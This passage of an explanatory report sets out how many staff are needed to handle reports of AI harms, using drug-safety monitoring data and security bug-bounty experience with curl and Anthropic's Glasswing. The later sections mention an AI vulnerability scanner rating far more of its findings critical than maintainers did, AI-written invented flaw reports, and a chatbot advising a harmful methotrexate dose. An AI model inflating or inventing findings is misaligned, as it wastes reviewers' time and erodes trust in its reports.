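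Ranking reports by severity can also lead a team to neglect problems reported by the wider public. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) found this tendency when simulated supervisors received more reports than they could process and put the highest-priority risks first, although they also dealt with more of the severe risks. A developer could guard against this neglect by reserving some hours each week for a random sample of low-priority reports. In the example, 5% of the team's time would be 42 hours, enough to investigate seven of them.

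### Clusters, duplicates and repairs

The square-root rule assumes that reports arrive independently, and they often don't. Hong and colleagues examined calls to New York City's 311 line for public services on 96 weekdays in 2017. The number of calls varied much more than it would have if they had arrived independently, especially at busy times of day, so the standard rule would have left the line short of staff. In their data, the safety margin should grow with roughly the 0.6 power of the workload instead of the square root. With the same β, the example would need about 30 people instead of 28. Reports about AI may cluster more than calls to a city, because a faulty update can reach every user of a chatbot on the same day.

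Duplicates can distort the estimate in either direction. If 200 people report the methotrexate answer, screening their messages takes 33 hours, but the flaw needs only one main investigation. A developer that allowed six hours for each report would plan for 1,200 hours, which is too many. Assuming that staff will merge duplicates perfectly makes the estimate too low, because they need time to find the matches and check each message for a new injury. The AI Incident Database had to deal with repeated reports and a backlog of submissions that did not meet its criteria. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) proposes recording an event as a "variant" of a known incident if it has the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems. Staff can then keep the details of all the events without opening a new investigation for each one.

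The example also leaves out repairs. Suppose investigators confirm five flaws a week, but the engineers who can change the model have time to fix only three. The list of unrepaired flaws grows by two a week, or 104 a year, and hiring more investigators would make it grow faster. The engineers usually work for the product team, which also wants them to build new features. A developer should therefore add repair and retesting to the formula as a separate stage and reserve engineers' hours for it in advance.

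## How much work drug safety reports create in practice

The staffing formula uses the number of cases at each stage and the time each case takes. Drug companies and regulators publish a lot about the number of cases but much less about the time. Their data can still help an AI developer estimate how much follow-up each case involves and how many false leads experts check for every real danger.

### Cases at large companies

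Navitas Life Sciences, which sells safety services to drug companies, runs a yearly workload benchmark called pvnet. Among the large companies that take part, the median number of individual case safety reports rose from 84,960 in 2007 to more than 200,000 in 2017. Most of the increase came from non-serious cases and from follow-up reports on patients the companies already knew about.

The median number of aggregate reports the companies wrote, such as periodic safety reports, also rose over the same ten years, from 70 to 258. A headcount based only on incoming cases would leave out the people who write these reports.

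These figures cover cases, not staff, so nobody can work out cases per worker from them. The number of staff a company needs depends heavily on how long the average case takes. Under the last section's assumptions of 30 productive hours a week and 80% utilisation, a company with 200,000 cases a year needs about 160 people for each hour spent on the average case, or about 640 if the average case takes four hours. Even a company's payroll might not include everyone who handles its cases, because drug companies may contract out the work.

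Estimates of cost are older and come from companies with something to sell. IBM's *Scaling safety expertise in life sciences* cites an estimate that drug safety budgets totaled about $4 billion in 2017, with a forecast of more than $6 billion by 2020. Deloitte interviewed senior drug company executives in October 2018 and concluded that companies could control the cost of case processing only by automating more of it. *Case Validation*, by the industry group TransCelerate, reports that the share of survey respondents who had automated at least part of the check that a case is valid rose from 60% in 2020 to 78% in 2021.

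### What reaches the regulators

EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected reactions, received 1,765,581 reports on marketed medicines in 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). That is about 34,000 a week, and only 0.5% more than in 2024. About a quarter were non-serious. The annual report's text describes a 5% fall in non-serious reports, but its table shows a rise from 415,462 to 435,085.

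The number of reports the FDA received each year rose from under 300,000 in 2004 to just over 1.2 million in 2014, according to Citeline's *Adverse Event Reports Rising, FDA Staffing Levels Not Keeping Pace*. Gerald Dal Pan, the FDA official in charge of drug safety surveillance, attributed most of the rise to reporting by industry but did not know exactly why industry was reporting more. An AI developer should expect similar unexplained increases, because the number of reports can grow much faster than the risk from the products.

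Recent counts of reports in the FDA's database, FAERS, differ. European Pharmaceutical Review gives a figure of more than two million a year, while the National Library of Medicine lists 7,150,527 events from October 2021 to the end of 2025, or about 1.7 million a year. The sources may be counting repeat versions of a case differently. Anyone using such a figure to plan a team needs to know whether it counts each case once or includes every version received.

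### Follow-ups, duplicates and recoding

In 2025 companies sent the European database EudraVigilance 1,526,106 reports about 883,993 cases, or 1.7 reports per case. The extra reports are follow-ups, like the late blood results in the methotrexate example. At this ratio, a developer that expected one message per injured person would plan for less than 60% of the messages it received. Follow-ups may take less time than first reports, but somebody still has to match each one to its case and decide whether it changes the assessment.

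These 1,174 companies averaged about 1,300 reports a year each, or 25 a week, though a few very large firms probably raise that average. At two hours per report, 25 reports a week would occupy about two people. In a company of this size, the number of staff could depend more on the need for a qualified person (QPPV), a deputy and cover at all hours than on the number of reports. Many AI developers would be in the same position.

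EudraVigilance also has 20,331 registered users at drug companies, which works out to 75 company reports a year per user. This figure doesn't measure productivity, because a registered user may work on cases all week or log in only twice a year. It also leaves out people who handle cases without an account.

EMA also has to check the reports companies send for duplicates. In 2025 it assessed 202,820 pairs of possible duplicates and created 106,666 merged master reports, up from 52,661 in 2024. EMA attributes part of the increase to a better matching algorithm and to clearing small clusters of duplicates in Canadian data. These checks produce no fixes, but if a person spent five minutes on each pair, they would take 325 hours a week, enough work for 13 or 14 people at 80% utilisation.

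EMA also corrected the coding of 66,150 reports in 2025, even though senders share a medical dictionary and have had decades to learn it.

Since 2015, EMA has had a team search medical journals on companies' behalf for reactions to certain medicines. This prevents duplicates, because several companies no longer each enter the same published case. The service created more than 58,000 case reports in ten years. AI developers could share a similar search. A single team could have found the journal article on bromism and passed it to every company whose chatbot might give the same advice.

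Even with all this experience, companies sent at most 96.9% of their reports on time under either the 15-day or the 90-day deadline. At their volume, that means tens of thousands of late reports a year. National regulators did worse, with at most 86% on time. In December 2025 EMA began automatically notifying every organisation of how well it meets the deadlines. A developer could produce the same measure from its ticketing system with almost no effort, and a worsening trend would be an early warning that the team is too small.

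### Looking for patterns across cases

A case handler who reads one report about mouth ulcers cannot tell whether the medicine caused them. Safety departments therefore also look for reactions that people report unusually often with one medicine. The usual starting point is a table of four counts:

| | Reports of this reaction | Reports of other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| This drug | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

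The *proportional reporting ratio* compares the reaction's share of reports for this drug with its share for all other drugs:

**PRR = [a/(a+b)] ÷ [c/(c+d)]**

Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports on one drug mention a certain reaction, or 2%. Of 99,000 reports on all other drugs, 100 mention it, or about 0.1%. The first share is 19.8 times the second (0.02 ÷ 0.00101). At the rate for other drugs, about one of the 1,000 reports would have mentioned the reaction.

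A ratio based on very few reports can be high by chance, so analysts add other conditions. *Disproportionality analyses of acoltremon* (2026), a study of a drug for dry eye, uses a common set of conditions: a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce. In the example it is about 298, far above the minimum.

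A rare reaction can reach the limit with only a few reports. If only three of the drug's 1,000 reports had mentioned it, the ratio would have been about 3, but chi-square would have been 3.8, just too low. With four reports, both measures would have been high enough, so one unmerged duplicate could lead to a review by a medical expert.

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which analyses reports from around the world for the World Health Organization, uses a related measure called the Information Component. It compares the observed number of reports, O, with the number expected if the drug and the reaction were unrelated, E:

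**IC = log₂[(O + 0.5) ÷ (E + 0.5)]**

In the example, 120 of the 100,000 reports mention the reaction and 1,000 concern the drug, so the expected number, E, is 120 × 1,000 ÷ 100,000, or 1.2. Adding 0.5 to both the observed and expected numbers gives a measure of log₂(20.5 ÷ 1.7), or about 3.6, where zero means that the two numbers match. The added 0.5 keeps small counts from producing extreme values. One report where only 0.01 was expected is a hundredfold excess, but it becomes roughly threefold after the adjustment.

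### Why a high ratio does not prove cause

All four counts behind the ratio of 19.8 are counts of reports, so they leave out patients who took the drug without trouble and those who had the reaction but did not report it. The ratio therefore does not mean that the drug makes the reaction 19.8 times as likely. *Drug-Drug Interactions Leading to Adverse Drug Reactions with Rivaroxaban* lists underreporting, selective reporting and the lack of data on how many people take the drug among the limits of such databases, and concludes that they cannot be used to estimate risk.

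The disease being treated may also raise the ratio. Patients with rheumatoid arthritis have complications whether or not they take methotrexate, and their doctors may report those complications under the drug's name. Publicity can have the same effect. After a newspaper article links a drug to a reaction, doctors look for that pair and report it more often, while the same reaction to other drugs goes unreported.

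Unrelated reports can also change the ratio. Suppose the packaging of the drug in the example changes and 1,000 patients complain of minor problems. The 20 reports are now 20 of 2,000, so the ratio falls from 19.8 to 9.9, although just as many people had the reaction. Companies that send in reports as a precaution, without good reason to suspect the drug, can hide a real signal in this way and create a false one elsewhere.

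So people have to check each flag. *Paediatric safety signals identified in VigiBase* describes how staff at Uppsala first check whether the product information already lists the reaction and briefly read the reports for a more likely explanation than the drug. Experienced clinicians and scientists then assess the remaining drug-reaction pairs in depth, using the individual cases and the medical literature. This two-stage process resembles the short expert check that saved hours in the previous section's example.

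### How well the screening works

The European Medicines Agency's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in EudraVigilance post-authorization data* (2010), a study led by Yolanda Alvarez, tested whether the ratio would have detected dangers sooner than ordinary methods did. Her team listed the 532 reactions added to the official product information of 191 products between September 2003 and March 2007, of which 405 were medically important. The team then applied the ratio to the reports that EudraVigilance had held at each date.

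The ratio would have flagged 217 of the 405 reactions (54%) an average of 2.45 years before anyone raised them in practice. It would have flagged 79 later than ordinary methods did, and it did not flag the other 109 during the study. The team concluded that the method should supplement existing ones, not replace them.

The workload was modest. The method produced 1,561 flags that needed evaluation, or 7.2 for each reaction it caught early. That is about 36 flags a month across all 191 products. If each flag took six hours to evaluate, the invented figure from the last section, two people could do the work.

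The gain of 2.45 years is probably too optimistic. A flag raised in 2004 would have helped only if a reviewer had believed it on the evidence available then, and reviewers would probably have dismissed some flags that later proved right. The study also counts a reaction as real if it was added to the product information, but companies and regulators make that decision, sometimes out of caution.

Researchers in PROTECT, a European project on medicines safety, later tested whether a better formula would help. They ran 15 screening algorithms, based on five statistical methods, on 220 products in seven databases. Four of the databases belonged to companies, one was national and two were international. Each month they compared the algorithms' flags with a reference list of known reactions.

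No algorithm performed best in every database. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (2025) summarises the results, which varied widely between databases, and reports that settings that caught more real reactions usually also raised more false alarms. Performance depended heavily on the threshold for raising a flag and hardly at all on the choice of formula. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* concludes that an organisation can choose whichever formula is easiest to use, and should set the threshold by weighing early detection against the number of signals and the resources it has. The threshold should therefore depend partly on staffing, because a team that sets it before counting its reviewers may produce flags that nobody has time to read.

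The PROTECT researchers also found that precision falls as a product ages. *Exploring the complexities* attributes this partly to the growing volume and variety of reports as more kinds of patients take the drug, and partly to publicity and regulatory action, which change what people report. The number of flags per real danger therefore changes over time, so a planner cannot rely on a single measurement. Screening reports separately by group, such as age or country, improved performance.

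### Ranking by the quality of the evidence

Caster, Sandberg and their colleagues at Uppsala tried a different improvement. Their program, vigiRank, still checks whether a reaction appears unusually often with a drug, but it also adds to the score for reports that are complete, recent or include a written account of what happened, and for reports from several countries. It then ranks the pairs of drugs and reactions so that reviewers can start with the highest scores. A pair with an unusually high count and none of the other features scores 0.023, and the highest possible score is 0.34.

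An early test of vigiRank used 264 past safety signals from EMA and 20 times as many pairs that were not signals. When one signal and one non-signal were chosen at random, vigiRank ranked the signal higher about 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the Information Component, the standard statistic, and 71% for a simple count of reports. VigiRank's improvement over the Information Component was real but small, and only slightly larger than the Information Component's improvement over simple counting.

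The results in daily use looked better. *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance* (Caster, Sandberg and colleagues, 2017) compared reviews that began in May 2014 with reviews of similar pairs from 2009 to 2013, when Uppsala relied on the Information Component.

| | vigiRank, 2014 | Information Component, 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| First assessments | 194 | 1,592 |
| In-depth assessments | 18 | 215 |
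| Signals | 6 | 19 |
| First assessments per signal | 32 | 84 |
| In-depth assessments per signal | 3 | 11 |

The last row matters most for staffing, because experts spend far more time on an in-depth assessment than on a first look. But the result is based on six signals. Uppsala also changed its working methods when it adopted vigiRank. A larger and more varied group of staff did first assessments in shorter, more intense periods. Caster and colleagues argue that these changes could affect which pairs go forward but would hardly affect the final verdicts. They also point out that reviewers worked down from vigiRank's highest scores, whereas the older system had them look at every pair that crossed a threshold for the first time. Part of the gain may therefore come from stopping early, and the comparison doesn't show how many signals were further down the list.

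In the study, first assessments took about two weeks in each round, with a new round roughly every six months. Some in-depth assessments were not finished until 15 months after the initial screening. A drug can stay on sale while experts spend that long investigating a suspected problem, but an AI developer will often have replaced the model by then.

### From 1.8 million reports to 60 signals

EMA's yearly figures show how much review takes place between collecting reports in a database and making a decision. EMA screens reports on medicines with an EU-wide licence, and national regulators share the screening of the rest. The Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), EMA's expert committee on drug safety, then assesses the signals that EMA and the national regulators confirm.

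| Stage in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports that EudraVigilance received | 1,765,581 |
| Potential signals that EMA reviewed in detail | 1,201 |
| Of those, closed as not valid | 894 |
| Of those, still open | 175 |
| Of those, kept under watch | 99 |
| Of those, assessed by PRAC | 33 |
| Further signals from national regulators, assessed by PRAC | 27 |
| All signals assessed by PRAC | 60 |
| Of those, led to new product information by the end of the year | 26 |

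EMA's staff reviewed 36 potential signals for each one that reached the committee, a precision of under 3%. That is lower than the 8% in the last section's invented example, even though these potential signals had already passed a first screening. Precision has been fairly stable from year to year, so it seems to reflect a settled choice about how many false leads are worth checking. The number of potential signals fell from 1,888 in 2020 to 1,201 (about 23 a week) in 2025.

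The ratio of 1.8 million reports to 60 signals, about 29,000 to one, doesn't show how many reports staff read to find each signal, because a signal can draw on reports from many earlier years and software does the first sorting. Of the potential signals that EMA reviewed, 27% came from the scientific literature and 4% from other regulators, rather than from the database. The table also doesn't include the number of potential signals that national regulators reviewed to produce their 27 signals.

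The signals that got through varied widely in seriousness. One was about elderly people who needed hospital treatment after a chikungunya vaccine, and it led to a formal EU review. Another, about dangerously low white blood cell counts with the antipsychotic clozapine, led to a letter to doctors. A third was about eyelash growth with the cancer drug afatinib. By the end of the year, 12 of the 60 signals needed nothing beyond routine monitoring, and 21 were still under assessment.

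Processing about 34,000 reports a week requires clerks, coders and software that can work quickly and consistently, while assessing 23 potential signals a week requires a few experts who can spend hours on each. If those experts are already fully occupied, a company could double its case-processing staff and still find no more signals.

### When companies had to search the same database

The EU tried to get more out of the EudraVigilance database by having companies search it too. The 2012 regulation on drug safety required them to monitor it and tell regulators at once about any new signal they had validated. In *Impact of the EudraVigilance Signal Detection Pilot termination by MAHs*, Savvaidou (2025) explains that the European Commission then agreed to begin with a pilot. From February 2018, only companies selling medicines with certain active substances had to search the database for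 signals.

Companies were an extra group searching for safety signals, and in the almost eight years to December 2025 they sent regulators 61 notifications by this route. Regulators judged 13 of them valid and confirmed one, which PRAC evaluated in 2023. By comparison, PRAC assessed 60 signals in 2025 alone.

Nobody has published how many hours the companies spent, but Pink Sheet's *Pharma Frustrated With Revamped EudraVigilance Database* reported that companies complained early on that the relaunched database was making them search through hundreds of case reports unnecessarily.

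EMA and national regulators were already screening the same reports, so companies were left to find mainly what the regulators had missed. The count of 61 also leaves out anything companies found in their own case files and acted on by other routes, such as applying to change a product's information or raising it in a periodic report. The low yield therefore suggests that a second search adds little when somebody competent is already searching the same data, not that companies are bad at finding dangers.

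The pilot ended because the European Commission's 2025 amendments removed the legal duty to send separate notifications, effective that August. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026) gives this legal reason and does not cite the poor yield, though one confirmed signal in eight years very likely counted against the scheme.

The new rule is broader than the pilot in that every company with a medicine on the European market must now monitor EudraVigilance and use it together with its other data. But companies can choose to search the database regularly for new signals or consult it mainly when checking a suspicion that arose elsewhere, at a frequency that suits the product's risks.

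Governments planning a shared database of AI incidents could copy the revised arrangement. One central team would look for patterns, and each developer would consult the database when one of its own reports raised a suspicion. If twenty developers each had to screen the whole database every month, they would mostly find the same things, and their staff would have less time to read reports from their own users.

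### What carries over to AI reports

The European ratios suggest what an AI developer should measure, namely how many messages each case brings, how many pairs of possible duplicates staff compare, and how many suspicions experts check for each one they confirm. The developer's values will differ, partly because its reports come from different people. Patients and consumers in Europe sent only about 6% of the reports that EudraVigilance received in 2025. A chatbot developer hears mainly from ordinary users, whose reports will probably be shorter, vaguer and more often about something other than safety.

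The proportional reporting ratio works only if people file the same event under the same heading. Suppose a developer has four reports of the daily methotrexate dose, enough to pass the threshold in the earlier example, but its staff file two under health misinformation, one under physical injury and one under product quality. No heading reaches the minimum of three, so the software raises no flag. EMA has to recode tens of thousands of reports a year even though the whole industry shares one dictionary, so a developer with a home-made list should expect to recode a larger share. It needs at least one person who is responsible for the list and corrects how others use it.

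AI developers could count users better than drug regulators can. A developer that hosts its own chatbot can count the conversations about medicines, so it can tell whether reports doubled because the answers got worse or because twice as many people asked. Dividing reports by conversations still gives a rate of reporting, not a rate of injury. Outside researchers cannot calculate this rate without the company's figures, and the developer itself may not have figures for apps that other businesses run.

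The developer could also search the conversations themselves without waiting for reports. The parallel in drug safety is searching patients' medical records, and people still have to check the signals those searches produce. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real-World Evidence to Inform Decision-Making* (2025) describes a PROTECT pilot that reviewed about 500 statistical signals from the records of British family doctors and closed more than 400 of them at the first check. It also cites a review of over 2,400 drug safety signals from 1986 to 2019, of which only 2.9% rested on epidemiological data and analysis.

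Frequent releases spread reports of a single flaw across several versions. Suppose a developer releases a new model every two months and receives 12 reports of a flaw in a year, spread evenly. Each version then has two reports, below the minimum of three for raising a flag. Pooling all six versions gives analysts enough reports, but they may be counting a flaw that engineers have already fixed. Screening both by version and across versions is probably the best compromise, though it produces more flags to check and requires intake staff to record the version in every report.

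AI developers have less need for statistics than drug companies because they can try to reproduce a reported answer. A drug company cannot repeatedly give a patient the same tablet to see what happens, but an engineer who reproduces the methotrexate answer has shown that the flaw is real, whatever the ratio. For wrong answers of this kind, a developer should have staff try to reproduce individual reported answers before it hires anyone to calculate ratios.

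Testers cannot reproduce some harms on demand. A user may become more isolated or more deluded over months of conversation without receiving any single answer that a tester could call wrong. A biased recruitment tool may reject each applicant for a plausible reason. To find such harms, a developer has to compare many cases, much as drug safety departments do. It needs an analyst who can tell a real increase in harm from a rise in reports caused by bad publicity. The analyst also needs a psychologist or an employment lawyer to judge the flags. Based on EMA's experience, most of the flags they review will not reveal a problem.

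## What trials of automated triage show about staffing

Language models can draft letters, pull facts from medical notes and sort reports, and staff who use them spend less time on each case. But the published trials measured time per case and accuracy, not whether safety departments needed fewer people afterward. In software security, people now use AI to write reports as well as to check them, and the teams that receive the reports have more work than before.

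### From Pfizer's pilot to language models

Pfizer ran an early pilot of automated case processing, which Schmider and colleagues published in 2019. It tested whether software could extract the facts of a case from the documents reporters send in. Training such software usually requires people to label documents by hand, which is slow and expensive. The review *Artificial intelligence integration in the drug lifecycle and in regulatory science* reports that entries staff had already made in the safety database could replace the hand labelling. The pilot tested feasibility with software older than today's language models, so it is a poor guide to how many reviewers a company needs now.

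*Assessment of the Efficiency of a ChatGPT-Based Tool, MyGenAssist* (Benaïche, Billaut-Laden and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent trial at Bayer in France, where safety staff write to patients and doctors whose reports lack details. Three workers handled 48 of these cases without AI, then 74 more using an internal version of ChatGPT to draft the letters. The average time per case fell from about 22 minutes to 17, a saving of 23% after adjusting for differences between cases and workers.

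Some of that gain may have come from practice, because all three workers used the tool in the second period and one of them was new to the job. Recipients answered 42% of the letters written without the tool and 36% of those written with it. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few letters the trial could have missed a real drop of 20 percentage points. Benaïche and colleagues did not study how reliable the model's drafts were, since a worker reviewed each one before sending it.

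They also estimated that the tool would have saved the office 8 to 14 working days a year, or about 5% of one person's job. The estimate is based on the 767 to 1,258 such cases the office had each year from 2021 to 2023.

*Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework for Identification of Cutaneous Immune-Related Adverse Events* (2026) found a larger effect on a harder task, searching clinical notes for immune-related skin reactions. Reviewers with a language model's help took about half as long as those without it. Their accuracy, measured by F1 score, rose from 0.77 to 0.88, and they agreed with one another more often.

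F1 combines precision with sensitivity, so it can hide how many real cases a tool misses, which is the error that matters most. A tool that misses one real case in five scores 0.88 if 98% of the cases it flags are real. A tool that misses only one in fifty gets the same score if 80% of the cases it flags are real. The second tool would be much safer, though it would save fewer hours.

Language models have more trouble judging whether a drug caused a reaction. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) cites a study by Kefala and colleagues in which models at first agreed with human experts on 45% of cases. Adjusting the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, raised agreement to 72%, still leaving disagreement on more than a quarter of cases. If one setting matters this much, a company has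 to repeat its tests whenever it changes the model or how the model runs.

Human experts also disagree with each other. In *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, experts aligned their criteria and then made 337 judgements about drugs in 55 American case reports. Their agreement was 0.76, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some of a model's apparent errors are therefore probably cases on which two experts would also disagree.

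### Missed serious cases

None of these figures shows how many serious cases a model would dismiss if it did the first screening alone. A developer could find out fairly cheaply by running the model on old reports that staff know to be serious. If the model flags all 300 reports in such a test, the developer can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of similar ones. The developer can repeat the test on every new version at almost no cost.

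Collecting the 300 reports takes longer, more than a year at the rate of five serious cases a week used in the earlier staffing example. The collection would also contain only cases that staff had recognised. If a support agent had closed the daughter's complaint about methotrexate as a billing matter, the test would not include it, and the software could go on missing complaints like hers.

Companies that sell or use these tools often report much bigger savings than the Bayer trial found. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* collects such claims about a related task, writing documents for drug regulators. Merck, for example, reported cutting the time for a first draft from 180 hours to 80. Nobody had independently replicated any of these reductions. The claim with the most explicit method, a fall from about 100 hours to 3.7, rested on a sample of two and an estimate of how long the work used to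 take. Claims like these are too weak a basis for a developer to cut staff.

### What human oversight costs

The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), whose reports have shaped drug safety practice since the 1980s, published its advice on AI in December 2025. CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) asks companies to match human oversight to the harm that an undetected mistake could do. It distinguishes three arrangements, using terms from the European Commission's ethics guidelines:

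- With a **human in the loop**, a person can intervene in every decision.
- With a **human on the loop**, people help design the system and monitor how it runs.
- With a **human in command**, people decide whether and when to use the system at all, and can override it.

A company that leaves people out of the first two arrangements should justify this with a risk assessment. When software performs worse than people, or the risk is unacceptably high, CIOMS wants a person to fully control the final output.

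Checking a sample of the software's output takes much less staff time than checking all of it. In the staffing example, people spend 167 hours a week screening 1,000 reports. If software screened them and a person spent five minutes checking each result, the work would still take 83 hours. Staff could instead investigate the 54 reports the software flagged and reread a random tenth of the 946 it dismissed. At ten minutes per report, the rereading would take 16 hours.

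Sampling, the cheaper check, is poor at catching rare errors. If the software missed 26 serious cases a year, staff would find one in the sample about every 20 weeks. If an update doubled the number of misses, they might not notice for months. Sampling is better suited to frequent mistakes, such as filing reports under the wrong heading.

Having people check every automated decision doesn't guarantee that they will catch every error. CIOMS warns that people are more likely to overlook very rare errors than common ones, and that they may trust a system too much once it has performed well. A worker who has approved 1,900 correct dismissals may well approve the next one without reading it properly. CIOMS suggests planting simulated errors during training, among other remedies.

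A mixed approach would probably give a developer the best value. Staff would read every report that mentions a death, a hospital or a child, and every report the software marks as uncertain. They would read a sample of the rest, and a larger sample after each update, because CIOMS recommends directing oversight at whatever has changed.

CIOMS also wants companies to plan for software failures. A developer that has replaced its screeners still needs people who can read 1,000 reports by hand in a week when the system is down. CIOMS expects AI to reduce the number of drug safety staff overall, but says companies may struggle to forecast how many they need. It also warns that a poor tool can create more manual work than it saves.

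### Time per report and total staff

Saving time on one task can have little effect on team size. If the developer in the example saved 23% of its screening time, as Bayer did with its letters, it would recover 39 hours a week, the work of between one and two of its 28 people. If the faster tool also raised slightly more false alarms, enough to cause seven extra investigations a week, those would use up all the time saved.

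Even software that did all the screening unaided would replace only about seven people, while halving the time that investigations take would free about six. A developer that wants to save staff time should therefore consider tools that help investigators before tools that screen reports. An investigation tool could, for example, rerun a reported question in hundreds of wordings.

These estimates assume that the number of reports stays the same. In software security it has risen, because AI has also made reports much easier to write.

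### What happened to curl's bug bounty

A small team maintains curl, a free program for transferring data with an estimated 30 billion installations. From 2019 the project offered a *bug bounty*, a payment for reporting a genuine security flaw. Curl's founder wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) that by mid-2025 about 20% of the reports were "AI slop" and only about 5% had turned out to describe real vulnerabilities. The team was receiving just two reports a week, but showing that a plausible report was wrong could take a long time.

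Stenberg's later posts, including *The pressure*, report that the project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive to submit invented flaws. It also moved its reporting channel from the bounty platform HackerOne to GitHub. It returned to HackerOne in March, without the payments, because GitHub's reporting tool lacked basic features such as private team comments and labels for sorting reports. Other open-source projects with bounties, including Ruby and Rails, had seen little or no increase in reports over the same period.

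Then the reports improved and the workload grew. By May the team was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

| Period | Reports to curl | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Not given | Over 15% |
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| Spring 2026 | More than 7 a week | About 15–16% |
| November 2026, one batch from Anthropic | 45 at once | 11% |

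The figure for spring 2026 comes from daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of another of Stenberg's posts. When two reports arrived each week and 5% were real, the maintainers had one real flaw to handle every ten weeks. At seven reports a week and 15% real, they have about one every week, and each needs a fix, a public notice and a search for similar mistakes. Precision had tripled, which would look like a success in any trial of triage software, but the maintainers were close to exhaustion. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that by November invented reports had practically disappeared and the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. The bounty had produced 87 in almost seven years.

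Since 26 October the project has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw. An AI developer could do the same with some technical flaws, but not with the methotrexate report, which contains a patient's medical details.

Companies that pay for reports can instead make reporters do more of the work. Anthropic's bounty rules on HackerOne require a working demonstration of the flaw and let the company close AI-written reports that are false or merely theoretical. The demonstration requirement filters out less than it used to because, according to Stenberg, producing one now takes "just a prompt or two". It would also be a bad rule for safety reports from the public, because a report like the daughter's is worth reading even though she cannot reproduce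 the answer her father got.

### When fixing becomes the limit

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026, uses the company's models to search for flaws in widely used software. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the results for open-source software, which shows where unfinished work accumulates.

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
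| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Of those, confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Of the confirmed flaws, reported to maintainers | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without the outside review | 3,225 |
| All flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The first shortage was of reviewers. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings. Anthropic has since sent many findings straight to maintainers, some of whom asked for them unchecked. Almost two thirds of the reports have now gone out without outside review, so maintainers have to check those reports as well as fix the flaws.

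The next shortage is of people to fix the flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Anthropic's public ledger had 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. The table's figure of 629 is higher because it includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report, as *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains. About 4% of reported flaws therefore have a fix by the ledger's count, and about 12% by the table's.

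Both percentages probably make the maintainers look slower than they are. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the analysis behind Poireault's article, shows that more than 4,600 of the ledger's 7,349 entries appeared after 8 September, so many maintainers had had less than two months to respond. Over the same period, though, the number marked as fixed rose by only 15, and the number marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to report it first. If so, some of the reviewers' work is wasted whenever repairs fall behind.

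VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94% of the reviewed findings were real. The curl project's experience suggests that VulnCheck and Anthropic are counting different things. Of the 45 reports curl received from Anthropic's scanner in November, its maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed another 36 as ordinary bugs. So 91% of the reports described a real problem, but only 11% described a security flaw. A developer testing triage software needs to decide beforehand which percentage it means by precision, because the first could make the software look excellent even if staff spend most of their time on trivial matters.

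Severity ratings have a similar problem. Cornelißen cites a count in which Anthropic's model rated 91.5% of its findings as critical or high, while maintainers put 51.3% in those categories. When nine in ten reports are rated that severe, the rating no longer helps staff decide where to start.

An organisation with enough engineers can handle reports in bulk. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asked Anthropic to send all its findings without validating each one. It received 112 reports and fixed most of them in a single release.

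AI can help with the repairs, but so far it has not removed the need for those engineers. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models of mid-2026 to patch six serious vulnerabilities. The models had a low success rate. Their patches often closed only some of the routes an attacker could take, and sometimes changed how the program behaved. Newer models have since replaced both. In November, Stenberg's team found that a few of the patches suggested by Anthropic's scanner were almost exactly right, but more often people still had to work out the fix themselves.

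A chatbot developer may be better placed than curl, because one repair can correct many bad answers. If software found 400 wordings that produced the daily methotrexate dose, a single change to the model might fix most of them. An engineer would still have to make the change, and a pharmacist would have to check that the model still answered correctly about other drugs. The developer should therefore count the confirmed flaws already waiting for repair before buying triage software.

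## What audits and inspections found when reporting systems failed

When investigators examine a failed reporting system, they usually find at least one of four problems: nobody was responsible for the reports, too few people had time for them, the people who read them did not understand them, or somebody noticed the danger and nobody acted on it. Hiring mainly helps when too few people have time for the reports.

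### Roche's 80,000 unassessed reports

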